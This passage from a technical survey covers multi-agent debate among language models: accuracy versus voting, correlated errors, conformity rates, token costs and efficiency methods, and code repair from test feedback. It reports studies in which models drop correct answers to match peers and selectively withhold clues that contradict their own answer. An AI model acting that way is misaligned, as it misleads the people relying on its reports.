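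Experiments can test whether real agents judge arguments well enough for discussion to improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues describe their agents' mean accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, as the theorem predicts. With Qwen2.5-7B, that is true of four of the seven benchmarks, where accuracy changed by about a point or less. On formal logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. That test has only 126 questions, so some of the fall may be chance, but accuracy also fell by more than four points on both mathematics tests.

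The largest drop may have come even earlier. Single Qwen answers scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the agents' mean accuracy in round 1 was 54.0%. On school mathematics the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. If round 1 is the first exchange, as seems likely from these numbers, reading other answers lowered accuracy substantially. That would also explain why a vote on the first answers won so clearly in mathematics.

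A more direct test gave results closer to the theory. The researchers ran the next round of the same debates five times on formal logic, using two models and a sparse layout. Mean accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points per round.

### Why the final vote gets weaker

The theorem is about the average agent, but the system's answer comes from a vote, which can become less accurate even if the average agent doesn't.

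In the example above, a vote among the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After the agents have read the same five answers, their beliefs move up or down together. Their average chance of being right is still 0.6, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time, and 66.2% after a second round. By then the agents have written 15 answers, and a vote among 15 independent answers would be right 78.7% of the time.

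*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of independence in groups of three copies of the same small model, testing three models in all. In the control, solitary agents revised their answers just as often but never saw one another's. After twelve rounds, three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three solitary agents counted as 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula for correlated votes, the correlation was at least 0.9 between debaters and 0.2 to 0.4 between solitary agents.

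Debate still slightly beat a vote on the first answers, by about one point with two of the models. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after solitary revision. Someone who trusts an answer because it is unanimous would therefore make more mistakes with debate.

Batra and his co-workers also tested when agents settle on an answer. For responses in which an agent had changed its answer, they forced the agent to answer right after reading the prompt, before it could write any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases after debate, compared with 22.3% after solitary revision. In many cases, the reasoning that followed probably justified an answer the agent had already taken from its peers.

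The agents did more than count their peers' answers, though, because the peers' reasoning generally influenced them more than the bare answers did. This influence improves accuracy only if right answers come with more persuasive reasoning than wrong ones. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform? (2025)* relies on the same condition in its theory of when debate helps a judge.

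### Protecting the majority's answer

One way to keep discussion from spoiling a good first vote is to protect the majority's answer. Choi and colleagues tried two rules for doing this. Under the first, an agent that agreed with the majority in the previous round keeps its answer. Under the second, each agent copies the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise revises as usual.

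After five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate averaged about 71% over the seven benchmarks, while debate under the two rules averaged 75.2% and 75.8%. Most of the gain came from arithmetic and school mathematics, where ordinary debate had lowered accuracy the most. A vote on the first answers, without discussion, scored 76.9%, so the rules mainly reduced the accuracy that debate lost relative to that vote.

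A third version, which freezes an agent's answer as soon as it is right, scored 82.9%. It is unusable in practice because it needs the answer key. Its score also overstates what better discussion could achieve, since even agents that guessed at random would improve if the software kept every correct guess.

### Can a message contain anything new?

Tran and Kiela's information argument supports the same conclusion. An ideal reader who sees the full context can't do worse than one who sees only messages based on that context, because the first reader could always write those messages too.

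But language models, unlike an ideal reader, can't work out every consequence of what they read. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" determines its answer, so the message "83 × 97" gives an ideal reader no new information. The message is very useful to a model that has failed to find the factors, because checking factors is much easier than finding them. Most mathematics problems are like this. The model could also have spent the tokens used for discussion on searching by itself, and this argument doesn't show which use is better.

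The argument also assumes that the message depends only on the context and chance. That is reasonable for copies of one model, but a different model can contribute facts from its own training that the first model lacks, such as a film director's birthplace. This may partly explain why mixed teams tend to gain more, although a vote can use much of the same knowledge.

In Tran and Kiela's tests with damaged context, the team that works in steps overtook the single agent when the researchers masked 70% of the tokens, and also when they replaced tokens at random. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, and had a small lead at the heaviest level of deletion.

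Models also sometimes write the right answer in their reasoning but don't give it as their final answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent did this on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right, and the team did it on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right. Passing information from step to step seems to lose some right answers.

### Ten copies, with and without discussion

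A debate combines talking with revising, and revising may help by itself. To separate the two, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model answer a question and then revise twice under one of three conditions:

- **Debate:** each agent saw its own last answer and the answers, reasoning and stated confidence of the other nine.
- **Unrelated text:** each agent saw reasoning about different problems.
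- **Solitary revision:** each agent saw only its own last answer.

In all three conditions, the ten final answers were put to a vote. So solitary revision here means ten agents working separately and then voting, which is much stronger than one model refining its own answer.

The GSM-Hard test has school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers, and the MMLU-Hard test covers five difficult exam subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions, with three runs each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the last round for the average agent and the vote.

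| Test and model | Debate: average agent | Debate: vote | Solitary: average agent | Solitary: vote | Unrelated text: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.4 | 20.7 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
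| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Voting was more accurate after solitary revision than after debate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. In three of the six, this happened even though the average debater was more accurate than the average solitary agent. Voting added an average of 2.7 points to the average agent's accuracy after debate and 6.4 points after solitary revision, as one would expect if debate makes the agents' errors more correlated.

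Agents gained surprisingly little from reading their peers' work on the same question. In five of the six rows, agents that saw unrelated solutions did better. The unrelated solutions may have helped a little by showing useful calculation steps or a clear format.

Agents in the debates abandoned right answers as well as finding them. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents dropped 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Because they had more right answers than wrong ones, the lower loss rate could still offset the corrections. At these rates, losses and corrections cancel out at an accuracy of about 59%, and the agents ended at 59.9%.

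The paper also reports a "sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5% for agents adopting the most common peer answer. This seems to include agents that already agreed with that answer, so it doesn't mean that 85.5% changed their answers to match. A safer measure of conformity is the share of agents that gave the most common answer. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, this was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after agents revised their answers alone.

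The oracle gap is the difference between how often at least one agent is right and how often the group's final answer is right. After debate, it ranged from 5.7 to 32.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this gap to conformity, but on MMLU-Hard it was even larger when agents revised their answers alone. For Llama, it was 41.7 points after solitary revision and 24.3 after debate. The gap was smaller after debate because fewer questions had a right answer from any agent. At least one Llama agent was right on 69.3% of questions after debate, compared with 89.3% after solitary revision, though with ten agents and four options, some of those right answers were lucky guesses.

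### How far the worst case generalises

The worst case was Ministral on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7%, compared with 48.3% for solitary revision and 24.7% for a single first answer. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' answers, compared with 7% to 21% in the other five comparisons. In 56 of the 100 cases where solitary revision succeeded and debate failed, a majority of the agents had been right before the discussion started.

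The length limits may have contributed. Agents were instructed to write at most four lines, the software capped each mathematics answer at 350 tokens, and agents received only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning. Under the same cap on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's final debate responses were unreadable because the model ran out of tokens before stating an answer. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens reduced debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3. In mathematics, fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable, but a tight limit could still have worsened the reasoning.

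Short answers probably also explain why revision helped so much. On the mathematics problems, at least one of the ten Qwen agents was initially right in 39.7% of cases, so no vote on the first answers could have scored higher. After two rounds in which each agent revised its answer alone, the vote was right 61.0% of the time. The counting model can't account for this gain. The simplest explanation is that each round gave the agents more room to calculate. A single agent with ten times the token limit and instructions to check its work scored 43.5%, compared with 25.6% for the ordinary short answer.

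In smaller follow-up tests, the larger Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern on GSM-Hard, scoring 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with solitary revision. No team answer changed between the last two rounds of debate. Debate did better in some tests, however. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 90% with debate and 87% with solitary revision on 100 MMLU-Hard questions. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% with debate on GSM-Hard and 50.0% without it, although solitary revision scored higher in the other three tests of mixed teams.

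### Agreeing on a mistake

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand according to how they failed. In 65, agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, a right answer came up during the debate but was not selected as the final answer. In the other 18, either a right agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems.

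So the agents in this sample fairly rarely abandoned a right answer outright. Usually, they shared a mistake and the discussion made it look better supported. These figures don't show how much harm debate did, because the sample contains only failures, and a vote might have failed on many of the same questions.

The benchmark's overall results mildly favour debate in the style of Du and colleagues. With three agents and two rounds, it averaged 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than a vote of five on the text tests with four of five models. Debates in which one agent had to oppose another did much worse, averaging 38.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer.

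Agents can also abandon a correct majority answer after the first round of debate. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), about 41% of the correct majorities that collapsed did so only in the second or third round.

### How easily do models give in?

Controlling what the peers say gives a cleaner measure of conformity. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier (2026)* tested 23 open models. Each model answered alone and was then told that several peers unanimously preferred a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required them to recall a fact in their own words. Making models less likely to switch has a drawback, because a model that never switches also rejects useful corrections.

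Larger models seem to conform less to their peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own (2026)*, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time when all seven peers opposed them, compared with 27.8% for models with up to 4 billion. When some of the peers took the model's side, each additional ally reduced conformity in the large models. In the small ones, the rate hardly changed until the allies were close to a majority, and it fell to 3.5% with four allies out of seven. Small models therefore behave rather like the agents in the counting model, which may be one reason that theory fits experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fairly well.

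### When can a minority win?

For discussion to beat a vote, agents must sometimes overturn a wrong majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when this is possible, using three rates:

- **c** is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- **a** is how often such an agent then also adopts that answer privately.
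- **γ** is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer win others over at a rate of (1 − c)γ and give in at a rate of ca. The minority grows only if the first is larger, which means that c must be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If agents always reconsider when everyone disagrees with them, and end up right 80% of the time, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a is also 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so a small minority can win even if its members hide their view half the time. If reconsidering is as likely to lead to a wrong answer as to a right one, γ is 0 and the minority can't grow. The model could explain both good and bad results for debate, depending on the agents and the task.

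Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models, mainly on tasks where each agent holds different clues and the team has to combine them. Discussion can help more on these tasks than on ordinary exam questions, because the messages contain facts that the other agents don't have. As predicted, teams gained less from discussion the further c rose above c*. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced c, and telling them to value cohesion raised it.

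Forcing agents to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers publicly as they did privately.

Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't. Turning off reasoning in the same models increased the gain from discussion.

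## What do several agents cost in tokens and time, and how can the cost be cut?

A debate typically uses about three times as many tokens as a vote with the same number of answers, mainly because the agents have to read one another's work. The gap widens as more agents join. Shortening the debate and sending fewer messages removes much of the extra token use with little loss of accuracy. Predicting which questions are worth debating has proved much harder.

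### Counting the tokens

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds, with a 100-token question and 400-token answers. In every round, each agent reads the question and all earlier answers, including its own.

| Round | Each agent reads | All three read | All three write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 100 + 3 × 400 = 1,300 | 3,900 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 100 + 6 × 400 = 2,500 | 7,500 | 1,200 |
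| Total | | 11,700 | 3,600 |

The debate uses 15,300 tokens, 3.4 times as many as the 4,500 needed for nine independent answers. Agents write 3,600 tokens in both cases, but they read 11,700 in the debate and only 900 when answering independently. If they read only the latest answers, they read 3,900 tokens in the third round instead of 7,500, and the ratio falls to 2.6.

More generally, let N be the number of agents, R the number of rounds, Q the length of the question and A the length of an answer. Both methods write NRA tokens, and a vote reads NRQ. A debate reads

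NRQ + N²A · R(R − 1)/2

if agents read everything so far, and NRQ + N²A(R − 1) if they read only the latest round. The table shows total tokens for the same question and answer lengths.

| Agents | Rounds | Vote | Debate, latest answers only | Debate, all earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3,000 | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| 3 | 3 | 4,500 | 11,700 | 15,300 |
| 3 | 5 | 7,500 | 21,900 | 43,500 |
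| 6 | 3 | 9,000 | 37,800 | 52,200 |
| 10 | 3 | 15,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 |

Measurements fit these estimates fairly well. In *GroupDebate* (2024), going from one agent to eight in a four-round debate multiplied the token count by 36 to 49, depending on the test. The formula for agents that read everything gives 39. Going from one round to four with four agents multiplied the count by 17 to 29, and the formula gives 23. The ratio of 3.4 in the first example matches the average Ferreira and colleagues measured, though their ratios ranged from 2.3 to 4.1 across tasks.

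The ratio is lower when the answers are short compared with the question. With a 2,000-token question, the first example's ratio would be only 1.5, because voting agents would also have to read the long question. Short answers are partly why Bertalanič and Fortuna measured ratios of only 2.2 to 3.4 with ten agents.

Large teams can use many tokens for little gain. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a debate among 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B was equivalent to only 1.12 independent agents on hard exam questions. The agents read about 91,000 tokens per effective agent, compared with 7,500 when agents revised alone. The team was 2.3 points more accurate than a single agent.

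### Why tokens, money and time differ

Since reading is faster than writing, providers often charge more for written tokens. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the three-agent debate costs 1.6 times as much as nine votes, not 3.4 times. But in March 2026, Amazon charged the same for read and written tokens with Llama 3.1 8B.

Caching can further reduce the number of input tokens the model has to process. When a new prompt begins with text the model has already processed, the software can reuse the stored results. In the example, an agent that continues its own conversation in round 3 has already processed everything up to round 2, so the three agents process at most 7,500 input tokens instead of 11,700. If all three read identical transcripts in the same order, they could share one cache and process only 2,500. Caching also helps with voting, since the model can process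 the question once for all nine samples.

Elapsed time depends more on how much can run in parallel. Each round of a debate has to wait for the slowest agent in the previous one. If an answer usually takes 10 seconds, but one in ten takes 30, a round with three agents lasts 15.4 seconds on average, and three rounds last 46. Nine parallel samples take 22 seconds on average, and voting can end sooner if five of the nine answers agree before the rest arrive.

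The difference in time between debate and voting is smaller on a busy machine, because the processor can work on other questions while one debate waits. When Ferreira and colleagues processed 100 problems at a time, debate took 1.6 times as long as voting.

On graduate-level science questions, the debating agents typically wrote only about 0.6 times as many tokens as the voting agents, because later answers could build on earlier ones. But with three agents that reason at length, the prompts in round 3 reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens and nearly filled the largest context window available.

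### Fewer rounds and fewer links

The simplest way to save tokens and time is to stop early. Wang and colleagues found that eight agents did as well after three rounds of debate as after fourteen. They also tried stopping debates automatically. One rule ended a debate when the majority answer had stayed the same and disagreement had stayed low over two successive rounds. This was about as accurate as always stopping after round 3, but it used 50% more tokens. Accuracy was close to its peak anywhere from round 2 to round 5, so choosing when to stop each debate could improve it very little.

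Removing links between agents, for example by arranging them in a ring, reduces the N² term. Li and colleagues found that the saving depends on the task. When agents judged which of two chatbot replies was better, in three of the tests a ring used 50% to 53.5% fewer input tokens than a full debate. On mathematics problems with pictures, it saved only 33% of all tokens, because every agent still had to process the picture.

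GroupDebate saves tokens by having agents debate in small groups. After two rounds, each group's answers go into a summary, and every agent reads the summaries from all the groups. With N agents in g groups, the agents together read about N²/g answers per round instead of N², but each agent also reads g summaries whenever the groups exchange results. The total is lowest near g = √(NR/S), where R is the number of rounds and S is the number of stages, or periods of debate within the groups. For eight agents, four rounds and two stages, this gives four groups of two. In the paper's test of that case, four pairs used 10% fewer tokens than two groups of four.

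In the original tests, GroupDebate used up to 51.7% fewer tokens than an ordinary debate and raised accuracy on MMLU by up to 25%. In a later comparison with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it used 40% fewer tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

A team can also be too large for its token budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats reading other agents' answers and reasoning as using the same token budget. If an agent has 2,000 tokens per revision, reading two 400-token answers leaves 1,200 for its own reasoning, and reading four leaves 400. The paper predicts the best team size without running a debate, based on how a single agent's accuracy changes with its token limit and how correlated the agents' errors are in their first answers.

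### Removing repeated answers

Much of what agents read is repetition. *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about hotel laundry. Each of 80 rooms has one comforter and two sheets. The number of pillow cases is double the number of sheets, and the number of towels is double that again. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pieces per room, or 1,200 in all. Agents 1 and 3 both correctly answer 1,200, but agent 2 counts too few pillow cases and towels and answers 720.

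In an ordinary debate, agent 2 reads two nearly identical solutions. S²-MAD compares the final answers and removes any response that matches the agent's own or one it has already received. Agent 2 therefore reads only one solution with the answer 1,200, and the other two agents read only the solution with the answer 720. An agent with no differing answer to read stays silent, and the debate ends when all the agents agree.

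With the token lengths from the first example, and if agent 2 changes its answer in round 2, this debate takes 5,400 tokens instead of 15,300. (A vote on the first three answers would also have chosen 1,200, for 1,500 tokens.)

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets. The debates used five agents and four rounds.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | GPQA |
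|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 92.8 (0.4) | 73.0 (0.7) | 83.7 (0.4) | 47.2 (2.2) |
| Vote of 40 | 94.3 (15.2) | 81.0 (27.9) | 88.4 (15.4) | 53.0 (90.0) |
| Ordinary debate | 93.3 (50.4) | 78.7 (70.9) | 90.8 (61.7) | 59.7 (109.6) |
| S²-MAD | 94.2 (2.8) | 77.3 (11.2) | 88.1 (4.7) | 60.8 (27.1) |

On GSM8K, S²-MAD used 94.5% fewer tokens than ordinary debate and was slightly more accurate. Zeng and colleagues reported an overall accuracy loss of less than 2%, but the loss on MMLU was 2.7 points. The reduction in tokens is smaller when agents disagree a lot, and it was only 51% on MATH with GPT-3.5.

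A vote over 40 samples is a baseline that uses many tokens. The tokens S²-MAD used would be enough for about seven samples per question on GSM8K and twelve on MMLU, and votes of that size might score nearly as well as a vote of 40. On GPQA, however, S²-MAD beat even the vote of 40 by almost eight points. It also won on GPQA with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, which makes this one of the better results for debate.

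Keeping agents silent when they have nothing new to read seems to protect accuracy as well as save tokens. In a test with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, S²-MAD scored 85.6% with 4,730 tokens. When agents had to answer again even with nothing new to read, it scored 80.8% with 9,450 tokens. Removing the filter on repeated answers raised accuracy to 87.6% but used 13,400 tokens. Agents may use repetition to judge how much support an answer has, and the filter removes that information.

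Removing messages mostly reduces the number of tokens agents read, so it may save little money where output tokens are expensive. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found that pruning alone didn't reduce cost very much. Its method therefore also cuts off long responses in the first two rounds, so agents see only part of what their peers would have written.

### Debating only when confidence is low

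Skipping the debate when the first answer looks reliable also saves tokens and time. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), one agent answers and the software measures the agent's confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the answer is final. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and all three revise after seeing one another's responses and confidence scores. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses a similar check, based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

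If a fraction p of questions goes to debate, the first example uses an average of 500 + 14,800p tokens per question. This equals the token use of nine votes when p is 27%, so almost three quarters of the questions must pass the gate without debate just to match voting. Any wrong answer the gate accepts with high confidence remains uncorrected.

*HCP-MAD* (2026) also limits the debate to two agents built on different models. Adding more agents gave comparable accuracy but used many more tokens. The debate also stops if the two agents keep swapping answers, each adopting the one the other has just abandoned.

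### Using the debate itself as evidence

Confidence measured before a debate is least reliable on hard questions. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) had six agents answer olympiad mathematics problems and ranked the agents by three common measures of confidence. When at least four agents were right, the top-ranked agent was right 67% to 87% of the time. When only one was right, the top-ranked agent was right between 5% and 34% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent picked at random.

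Their alternative is to see whether an agent keeps its answer when another agent challenges it. If it has faced D challenges, kept its answer r times and changed it c times, its survival rate is

SVR = (r − c) / D

When only one agent was right, the agent with the highest survival rate was the right one 47% to 49% of the time. Calculating this for every agent would require a lot of debate, so SVR-MAD tests only the most promising ones:

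1. All agents answer, and their initial confidence serves as a first score.
2. The agent with the highest score reads challenges from two or three high-scoring agents that disagree with it. Each challenge is a separate exchange.
3. The agent's survival rate replaces its first score.
4. If it has kept its answer against every challenger, and there have been enough of them, that answer wins. Otherwise, the process repeats with whichever agent now has the highest score.
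5. If the budget runs out first, the agents vote.

An agent that keeps its answer through two challenges settles the question after two messages, whereas one full round among six agents takes 30. If the agent keeps its answer once and changes it once, its score drops to zero and another agent probably gets a turn.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the number of tokens in thousands. The olympiad problems come from IMO-AnswerBench and the expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. SID-ET is a debate with a confidence gate.

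| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad | GPT-OSS-120B, expert | DeepSeek-V3.1, olympiad | DeepSeek-V3.1, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of six | 36.7 (45.4) | 13.9 (14.1) | 31.8 (20.2) | 14.1 (9.8) |
| GroupDebate | 41.8 (164.1) | 20.2 (111.0) | 40.1 (234.6) | 14.9 (108.7) |
| SID-ET | 38.7 (85.5) | 17.2 (39.6) | 33.8 (103.0) | 14.1 (33.7) |
| S²-MAD | 42.1 (131.4) | 21.0 (67.7) | 36.8 (154.7) | 16.7 (71.7) |
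| SVR-MAD | 42.8 (82.1) | 21.4 (39.1) | 41.5 (91.7) | 16.7 (30.3) |

SVR-MAD used 38% to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate rival debate method in each column. Its lead in accuracy is much less certain, since with GPT-OSS it beat S²-MAD by one or two questions out of nearly 300.

The comparison with voting isn't fair, because the vote used only six answers, while SVR-MAD used enough tokens to generate roughly 11 to 27. Jiang and colleagues also left out every question on which all six agents agreed at the start. They considered debate unnecessary there, but sometimes all the agents make the same mistake.

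### Can cheap signals find the questions worth debating?

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether software can choose the best method for each question. Two models with 8 billion parameters answered each question in three ways, each with a ceiling of 960 written tokens:

- a single answer;
- a vote of three answers, with up to 320 tokens each;
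- a debate in which two agents each wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator gave the verdict.

For the ideal choice in the table, a question is correct if any of the three methods got it right. The tests used 300 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Model and test | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate | Ideal choice |
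|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

On MuSiQue, choosing the best method for each question would gain about 14 points over always using the best single method. Some of this gain is luck, because a model that gets a question right half the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, even if all three use the same method. The figures therefore overstate how many questions suit one method better than another.

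Votes and debates also used different numbers of tokens under equal limits. With Llama on MuSiQue, a typical vote produced 26 tokens of output and a typical debate 518. Every call also included about 2,000 tokens of source text, so most of the tokens were input, and a debate used 2.4 times as many tokens in total as a vote.

The main signal was disagreement among the three votes, measured by their entropy. The entropy is 0 if all three agree, about 0.9 if two agree and about 1.6 if all differ. The table shows how often Llama's debate corrected a wrong vote or made a right one wrong.

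| Votes | Questions | Vote right | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differed, debate corrected far more answers than it spoiled, partly because the vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions. Debate changed 2 of those 12 right answers to wrong ones (17%), compared with 27% of the right answers when all three votes agreed.

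Of the 47 questions that debate corrected, 31 had at least two votes that agreed. Debate also spoiled 35 answers among questions with that much agreement. A rule based only on agreement can't separate the corrected answers from the spoiled ones, even with more data or a better classifier, because a unanimous right answer and a unanimous wrong one show the same agreement.

The best simple rule was to debate only when all three votes differed. It scored 45.0% with Llama, 1.3 points above always debating, and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.7 points above always voting. Both gains could be due to chance. The rule saves money compared with always debating, since Llama averaged about 4.7 calls per question instead of seven.

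Hu and colleagues also tried to find unanimous mistakes by asking Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong and whether it would change that answer. It changed its answer on all 127 unanimous questions, including the 66 it had answered correctly. The wording may have pushed it towards changing, and the team didn't test a prompt asking for a reason the answer might be right.

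## How does a model use the results of running its code?

Asking a model whether its answer might be wrong is a poor check, as the test with Llama's unanimous votes showed. When the answer is a computer program, a better check is to run it and show the model what happened.

### The loop, step by step

1. The model receives the problem, usually with a few public tests. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give.
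2. The model writes a program.
3. Software runs the program on the public tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its time, memory and access to other systems.
4. If a test fails, the software puts the result into words and adds it to the model's context, with a request to try again.
5. The model writes a new program. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a program passes every public test or the turns run out.
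6. The software runs the last program on the private tests.

Zheng and colleagues write the program from turn i as a sample

cᵢ ~ π( · | p₁, c₁, p₂, …, cᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)

where π is the model, p₁ the problem and each later p a piece of feedback. The model therefore sees all its earlier programs as well as the latest result, so a bad first idea stays in view.

The last step is necessary because a wrong program can pass the public tests. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a program has to sort n numbers in at most n moves, each of which rotates a stretch of the list. One of the model's programs swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which stays within the limit on all four sample lists. But it needs six swaps to sort four numbers in reverse order, and the limit for four numbers is four moves.

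### A bug and its repair

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, give a short example in which the task is to translate a function from C++ to Python. The function adds up i × j for all whole numbers with 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n. For n = 3 the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 9 = 25. The first translation amounts to this:

```python
def sum_pairwise_products(n):
    total = 0
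    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(i, n + 1):
            total += i * j
    return total
```

In Python, `range(n)` counts from 0 to n − 1, so i takes the values 0, 1 and 2 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The program never adds 3 × 3. The software runs a test and reports:

```
Failed: assert sum_pairwise_products(3) == 25
Actual Result: 16
```

The repair changes the third line to `for i in range(1, n + 1):`, and the function returns 25. This example comes from the prompt used to teach the model to debug, so it shows the intended behaviour rather than a model's own success.

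### Why this differs from self-refinement

Unlike self-refinement, a test run gives the model a fact that it didn't have: the function returned 16.

In principle, a model could work out the result without running the code when the program and its input determine the output, but it would have to follow every step correctly. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, point out that a model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time gets through 50 steps without error only about 36% of the time. Other results don't follow from the code, such as what a database contains or how long the program takes on a particular machine.

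Chen and colleagues compared debugging with and without test results on 560 code translation problems. GPT-4 scored 77.3% before debugging. Debugging raised its score to 78.4% at best when it had to judge its translations without running them, and to 90.4% when it had test results. Codex, an OpenAI model for code, started at 80.4% and reached 83.9% without running its translations and 92.5% with test results.

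Some of that gain comes from knowing which programs are already correct. The tests that guided the repairs here also determined the score, so the software revised only programs that had failed and could never break a correct one.

### What each kind of feedback shows

Feedback ranges from a single word to a full record of the run. The table applies the main kinds to the faulty function above.

| Feedback | What the model reads | What remains unknown |
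|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The program is wrong | The input, the size of the error and its cause |
| Error message | Nothing, because the program doesn't crash | The same |
| Expected and actual output | For n = 3, expected 25, got 16 | Which line is at fault |
| Passing tests as well | For n = 0, the result is correctly 0 | Which line is at fault |
| Variable values | i is 0, 1, 2 and the total is 0, 6, 16 | What the values should have been |

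**Pass or fail** carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Singling out one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits. Guessing is even less efficient than that suggests, because if a thousand edits are equally plausible, one failed attempt rules out only one of them. Adnan and Kuhn express the value of further detail as

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

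Here L is the location of the fault, b is the verdict, y is the program's output, and τ is the trace, the complete record of the run. I is mutual information, as in the argument about debate messages. The output determines the verdict and the trace determines the output, so the output contains at least as much information about L as the verdict, and the trace at least as much as the output. The inequality does not establish whether a model can use that information.

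**An error message** names the type of error and the line where the program stopped, which is often almost enough to identify the repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program uses Python's text-search library, `re`, without loading it. The message is `NameError: name 're' is not defined`, and the fix is one extra line. In another, a translated program subtracts the character "0" from a digit to get its value, which C++ allows and Python doesn't. The model fixed this when it saw the error message, but not when it was told only that the translation was wrong. The line number can still mislead, because the bad value may come from an earlier line.

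Crashes are also easier to repair than wrong results. Adnan and Kuhn gave four Qwen2.5 models up to five repair attempts per task. Wrong results made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, and 93% on LiveCodeBench.

Comparing the expected and actual outputs shows the size of the error, and several failures together can show a pattern. The faulty function returns values that are too low by 1, 4 and 9 for n = 1, 2 and 3, which suggests that the term n × n is missing.

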